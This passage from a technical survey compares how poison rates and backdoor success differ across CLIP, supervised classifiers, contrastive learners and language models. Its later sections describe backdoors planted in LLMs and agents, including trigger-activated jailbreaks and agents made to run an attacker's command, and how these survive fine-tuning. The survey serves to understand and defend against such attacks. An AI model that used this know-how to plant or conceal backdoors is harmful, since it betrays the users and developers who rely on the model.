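The result for Bai and colleagues' attack is hard to interpret. In a separate test, the attack needed both the trigger and its trained prompt, and success fell to about 10% when either was missing. A classifier that uses only image embeddings doesn't use a prompt, so the attack shouldn't have reached 100% against it. Xiang and colleagues also list the attack's original test, which included the trained prompt, as "downstream classification", so the figure of 1.0000 may come from a test that kept the prompt.

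### Why the same backdoor can fail in a search

Zero-shot classification compares one image with many texts, while a text search compares one text with many images. This difference helps explain the retrieval column, which can look strange because both tasks use the same image-text similarities.

Suppose a photo of a car carries a trigger for "airplane". Its similarity is 0.25 to the aeroplane prompt and 0.20 to the car prompt, so the model classifies it as an aeroplane. If someone searches CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures for "a photo of an airplane", and the 1,000 real aeroplanes all have similarities of about 0.28, the triggered car ranks 1,001st at best. The backdoor makes the car match the aeroplane prompt better than the car prompt, but not better than real aeroplanes do.

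It is unclear whether this explains the score of 0.0001. Xiang and colleagues specify this test only loosely, allowing image or text triggers and several ways of scoring. In their additional searches on COCO captions, they put the nonsense word "xbtd" in front of the search text as the trigger. The image-trigger attacks had no effect there, as expected, since those models had never learned the word. These results don't show that backdoored models are safe for search. In earlier experiments by Yang, He and colleagues, poisoned pairs made searches for sheep return aeroplanes.

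### How much do the prompts contribute?

The evidence suggests that zero-shot classification does not correct a planted association, but neither does a probe if the association is strong enough. This is a more limited claim than the one in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense*, which attributes "unique vulnerabilities" in CLIP's image encoder to the fact that zero-shot classification works by comparing embeddings.

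Attackers who can change the weights directly don't depend on prompts. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) planted a backdoor in CLIP's image encoder and tested it on Caltech 101, a dataset of object pictures. The attack succeeded 100% of the time both with prompts and with a linear probe. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, going from 84.04% to 83.99% with prompts and from 94.76% to 95.12% with the probe. *BadEncoder* also worked on CLIP with both kinds of classifier.

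These attacks are weaker evidence about why a few bad captions are enough, because their designers can move the embeddings of triggered pictures directly toward those of real pictures from the target class. A probe trained on real pictures will then assign the triggered pictures to that class. An attacker who only adds captions moves the triggered pictures toward text embeddings instead, so it is more plausible that a probe would resist the attack, as Carlini and Terzis found for some backdoors.

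The Carlini–Terzis row in the audit is more relevant because that attack works through captions, and the probe offered no protection against it. But the audited model started from OpenAI's weights and had only ten classes, while Carlini and Terzis trained from scratch with far less poison and tested on 1,000 classes. Their weaker backdoor is probably closer to what an attacker could achieve by posting a few hundred pictures online, and prompts may matter more when the association is barely strong enough.

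In the encoder swaps, the poisoned image encoder worked just as well with a clean text encoder, so the attack doesn't require the text encoder to learn anything false. It only requires "basketball" to mean roughly the same thing in a caption and in a prompt, which clean training already ensures.

A backdoor in the text encoder can affect classification only if the classifier uses text prompts. Xiang and colleagues built one by fine-tuning only that encoder, so that adding "xbtd" to a prompt about cars made it match aeroplanes. When that prompt was among the options, the model chose it for 99.1% of aeroplane pictures. A classifier that used only image embeddings gave the attacker's answer 0.17% of the time, because it never runs the text encoder.

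## Is poisoning harder when a model learns from fixed labels?

Fixed labels make poisoning harder mainly because people usually check them. An attacker who gets wrong labels into the training data seems to need about as few of them to poison an ordinary classifier as to poison CLIP. Four years before the first attack on a CLIP-style model, researchers planted an error in a face classifier using five mislabelled pictures among some 600,000. The usual claim that CLIP is a hundred or more times easier to poison comes mostly from comparing attacks that use false captions with attacks that keep the labels correct, and large datasets with small ones.

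### What a fixed label does to a poisoned picture

A supervised classifier turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and its last layer holds a list of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$ on its fixed list. The probability it gives to a class is

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(w_c\cdot h(x))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(w_k\cdot h(x))}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Training lowers $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the picture's label. This has the same form as CLIP's loss, so the slopes do too. Training pulls the picture towards the class on its label with a strength of $1-p_y$ and pushes it away from every other class $k$ with a strength of $p_k$.

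The difference is that the classifier's sum contains every class at every step, while CLIP's contains only the captions in the current batch. Suppose an attacker labels a dog photo "basketball", and the classifier gives it a probability of 95% for dog and 0.1% for basketball. Every time the photo comes up, the pull towards basketball is 0.999 and the push away from dog is 0.95. In CLIP, the photo gets a push like this only when the batch contains a caption about dogs (64% of batches in the earlier example), and the push dominates only at low temperatures.

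Training a classifier on fixed labels also avoids false negatives, which are matching examples that a contrastive loss treats as mismatched. Other basketball pictures carry the same label as the poisoned photo, so training doesn't push the photo away from basketball once the model classifies it that way.

Both differences should help someone attacking the classifier. Carlini and Terzis point out another that should also help, which is that a wrong label directly sets the answer while a wrong caption only moves an embedding. Based on the loss alone, fixed labels therefore look easier to poison.

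The protection comes from the hand labelling rather than the loss. Carlini and Terzis say this labelling cost an estimated several million dollars for ImageNet, but developers don't have to pay for it. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) mentions an image classifier trained on a billion pictures scraped from Instagram.

### Where the figure of 1% comes from

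Carlini and Terzis compare their poison rates, 0.01% for backdoors and 0.0001% for single photos, with the 1% that earlier attacks needed on average. They specify that the earlier attacks were clean-label. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman leave this out when they compare 0.0001% for multimodal models with 1% for supervised ones, so the type of model seems to be the only difference.

Researchers turned to clean (correct) labels because of human review. As Carlini explains, a network that can memorise its training data will learn a wrong label, but a mislabelled picture is easy to detect. Keeping the labels correct makes the attacker's job much harder. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors*, a 2022 paper, explains that when a picture with a trigger has a different label from the nearly identical original, the network must rely heavily on the trigger to tell them apart.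 With a correct label, the network can ignore the trigger.

The slopes above show how large the effect could be. If the network already gives a real basketball picture a 95% probability for basketball, the pull on a clean-label poisoned copy is 0.05. The pull on the mislabelled dog is 0.999, about 20 times as strong.

The 1% rate is not a measured minimum either. Carlini says researchers have used it as the attacker's budget for over ten years. Many later experiments start at 1% or above, even with wrong labels. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tests rates from 1% to 10%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses 5% to 20% on two datasets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. Its backdoors worked 96.67% to 100% of the time in every condition, so far lower rates would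 probably have worked too. According to the 2022 paper on subtler backdoors, wrong-label attacks usually need less than 1% poisoned data for almost complete success.

Some clean-label attacks also work at poison rates below 1%. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) reports a clean-label backdoor that succeeded 60.79% of the time with 25 poisoned pictures and 96.81% of the time at a poison rate of 0.5%. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) reports that an earlier method succeeded just over 10% of the time with 25 pictures. The number of poisoned pictures a clean-label attack needs therefore depends a great deal on how the attacker alters them.

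Dataset size also distorts the comparison. Many supervised experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, so a 1% poisoning rate means 500 pictures. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor used 300 pairs, a similar number but only 0.01% of the three million in the training set. They argue that at the supervised rate, an attacker would have to change a million pictures in CLIP's training set (1% of 400 million is actually four million). That assumes the required number grows in proportion to the dataset, but their own experiments suggested that it grows much more slowly.

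### Classifiers with wrong labels

The best comparison for a false caption is a false label. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, trained a face-recognition network from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They took a photo of one person, made five slightly noisy copies and labelled them all with someone else's name. The trained network gave that name to the original photo and to 20 new noisy copies. The attack worked in all ten repetitions, and accuracy on ordinary faces stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of the clean model's 97.83%.

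Five pictures in 600,000 is a rate of about eight in a million. The three-pair attack on CLIP used one in a million but succeeded only 40% of the time, so it isn't clear which model was easier to poison. Chen and colleagues' rate is also approximate, because they balanced the data by drawing 90 pictures of each person in every epoch. If the target person had an average number of pictures (about 470), each epoch included roughly one poisoned picture, which matches eight in a million. If the person had only 100 pictures, each epoch included about four.

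For backdoors, Chen and colleagues used patterns such as a pair of glasses drawn onto the face. The training pictures had faint glasses, and the test pictures had fully visible ones:

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | Share of the data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple sunglasses, medium or large | 57 | about 0.01% | over 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, large | 57 | about 0.01% | 7.25% |
| Black-framed glasses, medium | 115 | about 0.02% | 22.13% |
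| Any of the glasses tested | 577 | about 0.1% | over 90% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they change a larger area around the eyes. At the same rate of 0.01%, CLIP backdoors succeeded between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the study, which overlaps with the range Chen and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also used a stricter test, which required the network to be more than 85% confident in the wrong name, while the CLIP studies only required the wrong answer to score highest.

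They then repeated the attacks on a network that other researchers had already trained on faces, retraining only its last layer. Five noisy copies of a photo were still enough for 100% success. Results for patterns varied widely, so the choice of trigger can matter more than the choice of objective. A pattern of random noise blended into the face reached 99.86% with 11 poisoned pictures, while a Hello Kitty cartoon needed 1,154 to reach 92.70%.

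A face dataset is unusual because the faces are aligned, so a pair of glasses always appears in the same place. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) worked with ImageNet and larger sets of ordinary objects, aiming to give a single model a separate backdoor for every class. As a baseline, they gave each class its own random coloured patch, pasted the patches onto random pictures and changed each picture's label to the class of its patch.

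| Training pictures | Classes | Poisoned pictures | Poisoned pictures per class | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 1.28 million | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 2.1% |
| 1.28 million | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 100% |
| 3.0 million | 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 | 99.98% |
| 5.5 million | 4,000 | 12,000 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 7.8 million | 6,000 | 12,000 | 2 | 0.02% |

Six wrong labels per backdoor in a set of three million pictures is a rate of 0.0002%, a fiftieth of the rate in Carlini and Terzis's attack. But this probably understates how many poisoned pictures a single backdoor would need on its own. All 12,000 poisoned pictures had a patch in the same corner, and together they may have trained the network to attend to that corner. Schneider and colleagues found no sign that poisoning some classes helped the baseline in others, although they tested this with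 only one poisoned picture in each of the other classes, too few to work under any of the conditions in the table. Their patch also covered 3.8% of the picture, compared with about 0.5% in the CLIP attack.

(Schneider and colleagues themselves say that most poisoning attacks need over 0.1% of the data to target one class, and cite Chen and colleagues among others. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses needed about a tenth of that.)

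The timing also suggests memorisation. The network learned the baseline patches only after about 70 epochs, when it had begun to overfit, and stopping training earlier prevented the attack. Each patch appeared in so few examples that learning it as a feature would have helped the network little. CLIP learned its backdoors in 30 epochs, but from hundreds of pictures with the same trigger, so the comparison doesn't show that CLIP memorises faster.

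Theory doesn't set a minimum share of poisoned data for attacks on supervised models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies attacks that use a single poisoned example. According to the paper, earlier guarantees of success were tightest when the poison made up a large share of the data, or else assumed a large fixed number of poisoned examples. Those conditions reflect what researchers had been able to prove, and don't show that an attacker needs that much poison.

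### When the attacker can't supply a label

If false labels are the reason poisoning takes few examples, an attacker who can't attach labels should need more. Semi-supervised learning is one way to test this. The developer labels a few pictures by hand and adds many unlabelled ones. During training, the model guesses labels for the unlabelled pictures and learns from its guesses.

Carlini attacked such models by adding only unlabelled pictures, a series of blends between a correctly labelled picture of the target class and the photo he wanted misclassified. The model learns the labelled picture first, then gives the same label to the blend most like it, and so on until it reaches the chosen photo. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data succeeded in 67% of attempts, averaged over three datasets and three training methods. Poisoning 0.5% succeeded in 91%.

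Carlini and Terzis note that 0.1% is 1,000 times the poisoning rate they needed for CLIP. But 0.1% of CIFAR-10 is only about 50 pictures, or about 17 times the three they needed for CLIP. Most of those 50 pictures carry the label from one image to another, which a false caption does in a single step.

Carlini's attack also worked better on more accurate training methods. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded over 80% of the time against three recent methods but rarely against four older ones, whose accuracy never got much above 60%. When he made the recent methods less accurate by shortening training and using a smaller network, they became harder to attack. Carlini and Terzis found that larger CLIP models were also easier to poison, so the link between accuracy and vulnerability to poisoning isn't unique to contrastive training.

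### Contrastive learning without captions

A fair test would change only the loss and keep the pictures, poisoned examples, trigger, network and measure of success the same. Someone could turn every ImageNet label into a caption such as "a photo of a basketball", then train one model on the labels and another on the captions. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The closest comparison is image-only contrastive learning, which has a contrastive objective but no captions. The attacker can add pictures but can't choose their pairs, because methods such as SimCLR always pair two views of the same picture. The usual attack therefore puts the trigger on real pictures of the target class and relies on training to link the trigger to the class. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) adapts its image-only attack to CLIP by replacing the reference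 picture from the target class with a sentence such as "a photo of a dog".

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, compared supervised learning with three image-only methods on the same three datasets, poisoning 1% of the training data each time. They used the same network design throughout and set the training length so that the models reached similar accuracy, which took 20 epochs with labels and 500 without. Two of their three supervised attacks were clean-label, and the third used wrong labels and a trigger that a second network generated for each image.

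| Dataset | Two clean-label attacks (supervised) | Wrong-label attack (supervised) | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.7% and 31.5% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.7% and 83.7% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet100 | 98.4% and 84.2% | 98.2% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% |

On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attacks succeeded 42% to 48% of the time on contrastive models and 84% to 98% on supervised ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if contrastive losses were generally easier to poison. On CIFAR-10, however, SimCLR and MoCo were easier to poison than a supervised model attacked with clean-label poison, and only the wrong-label attack did better than the attack on SimCLR.

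Part of this pattern may come from the experiment's design. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100 each have 50,000 training pictures, with 500 per class, so poisoning 1% of the pictures would take up the whole target class. A supervised model could then learn to recognise the class by its trigger alone. On CIFAR-10, the same 500 pictures are only a tenth of the class, which may be why the clean-label attacks did worse there.

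The figures are also noisy. For what appears to be the same 5×5-pixel patch on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report success rates of 33.2%, 49.2% and 53.1% for SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo in one place and 57.0%, 34.6% and 45.6% in another. Differences of 10 or 20 percentage points between methods therefore mean little, but the gap on ImageNet100 is larger.

### Two ways of learning a trigger

Li and colleagues also found that, in supervised training, the loss on poisoned pictures fell faster than the loss on clean ones, in some cases to almost zero within a few epochs. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at about the same pace. A defence that looks for pictures with unusually low loss early in training therefore caught 92.8% of the poisoned pictures with a supervised model when it flagged 1% of the data, but only 2.4% with a SimCLR model.

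How quickly a model learns poisoned images relative to clean ones depends on the kind of training rather than on the images themselves. Li and colleagues took an encoder that already had a backdoor from SimCLR training and trained it further on a small labelled set that included more poisoned images. The loss then fell much faster on the new poisoned images than on the clean ones, as in ordinary supervised training.

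One explanation for the difference between supervised and image-only contrastive models is what each has to learn from a poisoned picture. A supervised model can learn the trigger from the poisoned pictures and the real class from the clean ones. An image-only contrastive model has to learn both from the same picture, because only the real content connects that picture to the rest of the target class. The trigger connects the poisoned pictures to one another.

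If that explanation is right, a trigger that hides too much of the picture should break the contrastive attack but not the supervised one. When Li and colleagues enlarged the patch, success on supervised models rose quickly and stayed near 100%. On contrastive models it rose and then collapsed:

| Width of the patch in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
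| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

In the embeddings of supervised models, poisoned pictures formed a cluster well away from clean pictures of the target class, even though they had the same label, whereas in contrastive models the two groups overlapped. Li and colleagues measured the overlap by counting how many of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class pictures were poisoned. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, and roughly as many were clean pictures of the target class.

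A poisoned CLIP model looks more like a supervised classifier in this respect, because its triggered pictures are also far from clean ones, including real pictures of the target class. A caption gives the model the answer, as a label does, so the picture doesn't need any real content from the target class. But CLIP isn't like a supervised classifier in every way, since searching for low loss works badly on both CLIP and SimCLR.

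Another comparison comes from attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy instead. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022), two kinds of poison reduced a supervised model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.7% and 19.9%, while an image-only contrastive model trained on the same poisoned pictures still reached 81.5% and 91.3%. The poison added a different noise pattern to each class, which the supervised model could use as a shortcut to the label. The contrastive model trained without labels, so it couldn't learn that shortcut. Poison designed for contrastive models lowered their accuracy further, to between 60.7% and 68.0%, but it also reduced the supervised model's accuracy to about 10%.

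### Objective, wrong pairing or lack of review

The following attacks differ in whether the attacker could attach a false answer to a picture:

| Attack | False answer attached? | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One face, fixed labels (Chen and colleagues) | yes | 5 | 0.0008% | 100% |
| One photo, CLIP (Carlini and Terzis) | yes | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Sunglasses trigger, fixed labels (Chen and colleagues) | yes | 57 | 0.01% | over 90% |
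| Patch trigger, CLIP (Carlini and Terzis) | yes | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| One photo, semi-supervised, CIFAR-10 (Carlini) | no | about 50 | 0.1% | 17 of 24 attempts |
| Trigger, image-only contrastive, ImageNet100 (Li and colleagues) | no | about 500 | 1% | 42% to 48% |

Pairing an image with the wrong caption or label appears to explain most of the difference between CLIP's poison rates and the usual 1%. When attackers can do this, supervised and contrastive models both need only a handful of poisoned examples to target a single picture and tens to hundreds to plant a backdoor, but both usually need more when attackers can't. Dataset size explains part of the rest, because 1% of a small dataset can be fewer pictures than 0.01% of a large one.

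Whether developers review the training data determines which attacks are possible, but it doesn't change how a model learns. Chen and colleagues had to assume an insider, such as someone on the team that labels the pictures, whereas an attacker targeting CLIP only needs to post captioned pictures online. This difference would disappear if a developer took fixed labels from the web without checking them.

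This leaves little for the contrastive objective to explain, at least in these experiments. The image-only results show that a contrastive loss doesn't make a model easy to poison when the attacker can't choose the pairs. But they can't show whether the loss makes false pairs more effective, because those models were never trained on any. The comparison between faces and captioned photos can't show this either, because the datasets, networks and triggers all differ. The loss could still make false pairs several times more or less effective, but the evidence doesn't support a hundredfold effect.

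## Is poisoning harder when a model learns to predict the next token?

Next-token training doesn't seem to make poisoning much harder. In one large test, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models trained on up to 260 billion tokens. But the researchers tested an easy behaviour before any safety training, and other behaviours have needed far more poisoned data.

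### Every token is a label

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t}), \qquad p(v\mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u\in V}\exp(z_u)}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, $z_v$ is the score the model gives token $v$ at that position, and $V$ is the vocabulary, a fixed list of usually tens of thousands of tokens or more. This is the supervised classifier's loss, with the vocabulary as the list of classes and a new classification problem at every position. The correct class is the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

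The pull towards the correct next token and the pushes away from the others work as they do in a classifier. Suppose a model gives "cat" a 40% probability after "the dog chased the" and "basketball" 0.1%. If a poisoned document has a rare trigger word earlier in the sentence and "basketball" as the next word, the pull towards "basketball" is 0.999 and the push away from "cat" is 0.4.

At every step, a language model's loss compares the poisoned token with the whole vocabulary, so the most likely clean continuation is always among the competitors, which isn't guaranteed in CLIP. The other documents in the batch don't appear in the poisoned document's loss.

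An attacker poisoning a language model also has to write the unwanted continuation, because the model learns to produce whatever follows the trigger. If that continuation should vary with the context, the poisoned documents have to include examples of that variation. With a contrastive model, a false caption only has to mention basketball, because the user's own list of prompts later turns that association into an answer.

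### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The larger models therefore trained on much more clean text, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 at every size.

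| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues poisoned models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can't be detected at that stage, because a model without safety training will usually continue a harmful text anyway.

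The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts and compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without it. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

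Model size and the amount of clean text grew together in these runs, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples could have hidden some of the effect of diluting the poison. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share of the training data. The experiment used 72 models, with three random seeds for each setting.

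A second experiment planted a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its published intermediate versions. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. They also inserted fully poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches. Four poisoned batches were enough each time, but at 1,024 examples per batch that is about 4,100 examples, far more than 250.

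The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The language-switching attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo passed an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, in which $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones:

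$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

According to the formula, raising $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success only from about 32 to 37. The observed numbers were higher, at 50 to 90, so the formula predicts the trend better than the exact count. The learning rate mattered much more. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the required number from 20 to 90.

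These results weaken the idea that only contrastive learning can be poisoned at tiny rates. Poisoned tokens made up 1.6 in a million of the largest model's training data, close to the one in a million of the three-pair attack on CLIP. The language models had no image to attach to a concept, no in-batch negatives and no class prompts. But both kinds of attack rely on a rare trigger or photo that the clean data contains no information about.

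### A document is not a pair

The counts "250 documents" and "300 pairs" use different units. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, each a separate prediction target. A CLIP pair has one caption, which the loss scores as a whole.

The CLIP models of Carlini and Terzis trained on each poisoned pair 30 times, whereas language models usually train on most of their text only once. This makes poisoning a language model with 250 documents look more impressive.

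The planted behaviours also differ. In a gibberish attack, the random tokens change from one document to the next, so the model only has to learn that anything may follow the trigger. An attacker who wants a dog classified as a basketball needs "basketball" to outscore 999 other classes. Gibberish is probably easier to teach, though nobody has measured the two on a common scale.

### A batch that only dilutes

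The earlier batch-size result for code-summarising models comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*. They fine-tuned three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to write short descriptions of Java code. The models generate each description token by token, so their training uses the next-token loss with the code as context. In poisoned examples, the code contained a trigger and the description was a fixed sentence the attacker chose.

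With 10 poisoned examples among 10,000, average success fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. No other example competes with the poisoned one in this loss, so the effect must come from the way training combines examples. In plain gradient descent, a batch of $B$ examples changes the weights by

$$-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the slope of the loss for example $i$. At a batch size of 1, a poisoned example gets an update to itself. At 32, it contributes a thirty-second of an update, and the rest comes from clean examples. Each clean example's contribution shrinks by the same factor, but thousands of clean examples push the weights in similar directions, so the model can still learn the ordinary task.

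Part of the drop may be due to undertraining. Wang and colleagues report only one learning rate, and ten epochs provide 100,000 updates at a batch size of 1 but only about 3,100 at 32. PLBART was badly undertrained at a batch size of 32. It scored 2.7 on ordinary descriptions, compared with 18.3 for the clean model, so it had barely learned the task, let alone the backdoor. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ still scored above 17, compared with about 19 for clean models, so undertraining is a weaker explanation for them.

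Large batches don't generally protect a model from poisoning. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, the 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random through billions of tokens, so nearly every one must have been the only poisoned document in its batch. In their language-switching tests, models even needed more poisoned examples when these made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, perhaps because the number of updates that involve poison also matters.

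A larger batch dilutes a poisoned example in both language models and CLIP. But in CLIP, the other captions in the batch also enter the poisoned pair's loss, where they can push the image away from its true description. It is therefore risky to infer from the code models that larger batches would protect CLIP.

### When the share matters again

Even in next-token training, a fixed number of poisoned examples doesn't always keep working as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues put 20 poisoned examples into datasets of different sizes. With a fixed trigger, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with up to 300,000 training examples. With the full set of 454,451, success fell to 2.16% on CodeT5 and 2.94% on CodeT5+. PLBART never learned the backdoor at any of these sizes. The best result on the full set was 14.1%, with a slightly variable trigger. Wang and colleagues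 use a generous standard in counting this as a successful backdoor.

Carlini and Terzis saw a similar drop with 75 pairs, where the backdoor weakened once the dataset passed a million. Dilution seems to weaken a backdoor when the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum needed, but not when it is well above that. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, which suggests that 250 is fairly close to the minimum for models of up to 13 billion parameters. It could therefore be too few for much larger datasets.

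The poison's share of the training data also matters when clean text covers the same subject. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault, without a trigger. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then checked whether each model gave a higher probability to sentences that favoured the attacker's choice than to the same sentences with the names swapped.

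Graf and colleagues kept the poison rate fixed, so the largest model trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The bias stayed roughly the same across model sizes, though it should have grown if only the amount of poison mattered. The bias may already have been close to its maximum, particularly at the higher rates. Another possible explanation is that ordinary web pages also discuss Citroën and Renault, so clean text competes with the poison, which doesn't happen when the attacker uses a rare trigger.

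The poison rate also matters when poison degrades a model's overall performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text as they corrupted more of its training data. The damage grew as a power of the poison rate. In the simplest theory, that power is 2, because a small share of poison shifts the weights by a proportional amount, and a small shift away from the minimum of the clean loss raises that loss in proportion to the square of the shift. Halving the poison rate would then cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues found powers that weren't whole numbers and suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data are responsible. They did not test backdoors.

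### What later training does to the backdoor

Before a pretrained language model goes into use, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then often train it to prefer better answers, for instance with direct preference optimisation (DPO). If this later training removed planted behaviours, next-token models would be safer in practice than the pretraining results suggest.

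Some experiments suggest that it is, since later training weakened the planted backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. With at least 100 such examples, the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%, and on Pythia it fell almost to zero. However, these examples directly discourage the planted behaviour of answering in German. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor, though one planted during SFT, not pretraining.

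*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that an earlier study poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four different aims, and that three of the planted behaviours measurably lasted through SFT and DPO. The jailbreak, a trigger that makes a model ignore its safety rules, lasted least well. Safety training works directly on how a model responds to harmful requests, but it would not normally include a trigger for gibberish.

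Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining through later training. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned to make the models run a command chosen by the attacker. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. All the later training was clean and consisted of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

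With the more effective of two trigger types, the finished agents ran the attacker's command on 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With the other type, even the largest reached only 10.5%. SFT exposed the backdoor, because the pretrained models hadn't yet learned the conversation format Hu and colleagues used to test them. DPO then left the success rate almost unchanged.

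Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt was bad, so their success rates are higher than they would be under the usual measure. If every attempt had the same chance of succeeding, a success rate of 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt. The average would be higher if some prompts were much easier to exploit than others. Hu and colleagues reasonably argue that the 32-attempt measure suits an agent that meets the trigger many times, but it isn't comparable with a single classification by CLIP.

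Hu and colleagues also needed many poisoned documents to attack their largest model. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the corpus contained about 500,000 of them. With the less effective trigger, cutting this to 2,500 reduced the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%, in a single run at each poisoning rate. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents Souly and colleagues used. A similar amount of poisoned text thus produced a reliable gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study but had almost no effect in Hu and colleagues' study, where the behaviour was more specific and had to survive further training.

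The studies also found different effects of model size. Larger models were more vulnerable after clean training in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but in Graf and colleagues' experiment the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted bias after SFT and the larger ones kept under 15%. The planted behaviours differ, since a bias between two companies affects ordinary conversation and a rule with a trigger doesn't. The amount of text per parameter differs too, because Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens at every size. Neither study tested models close in size to the leading commercial ones.

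### Models that describe pictures

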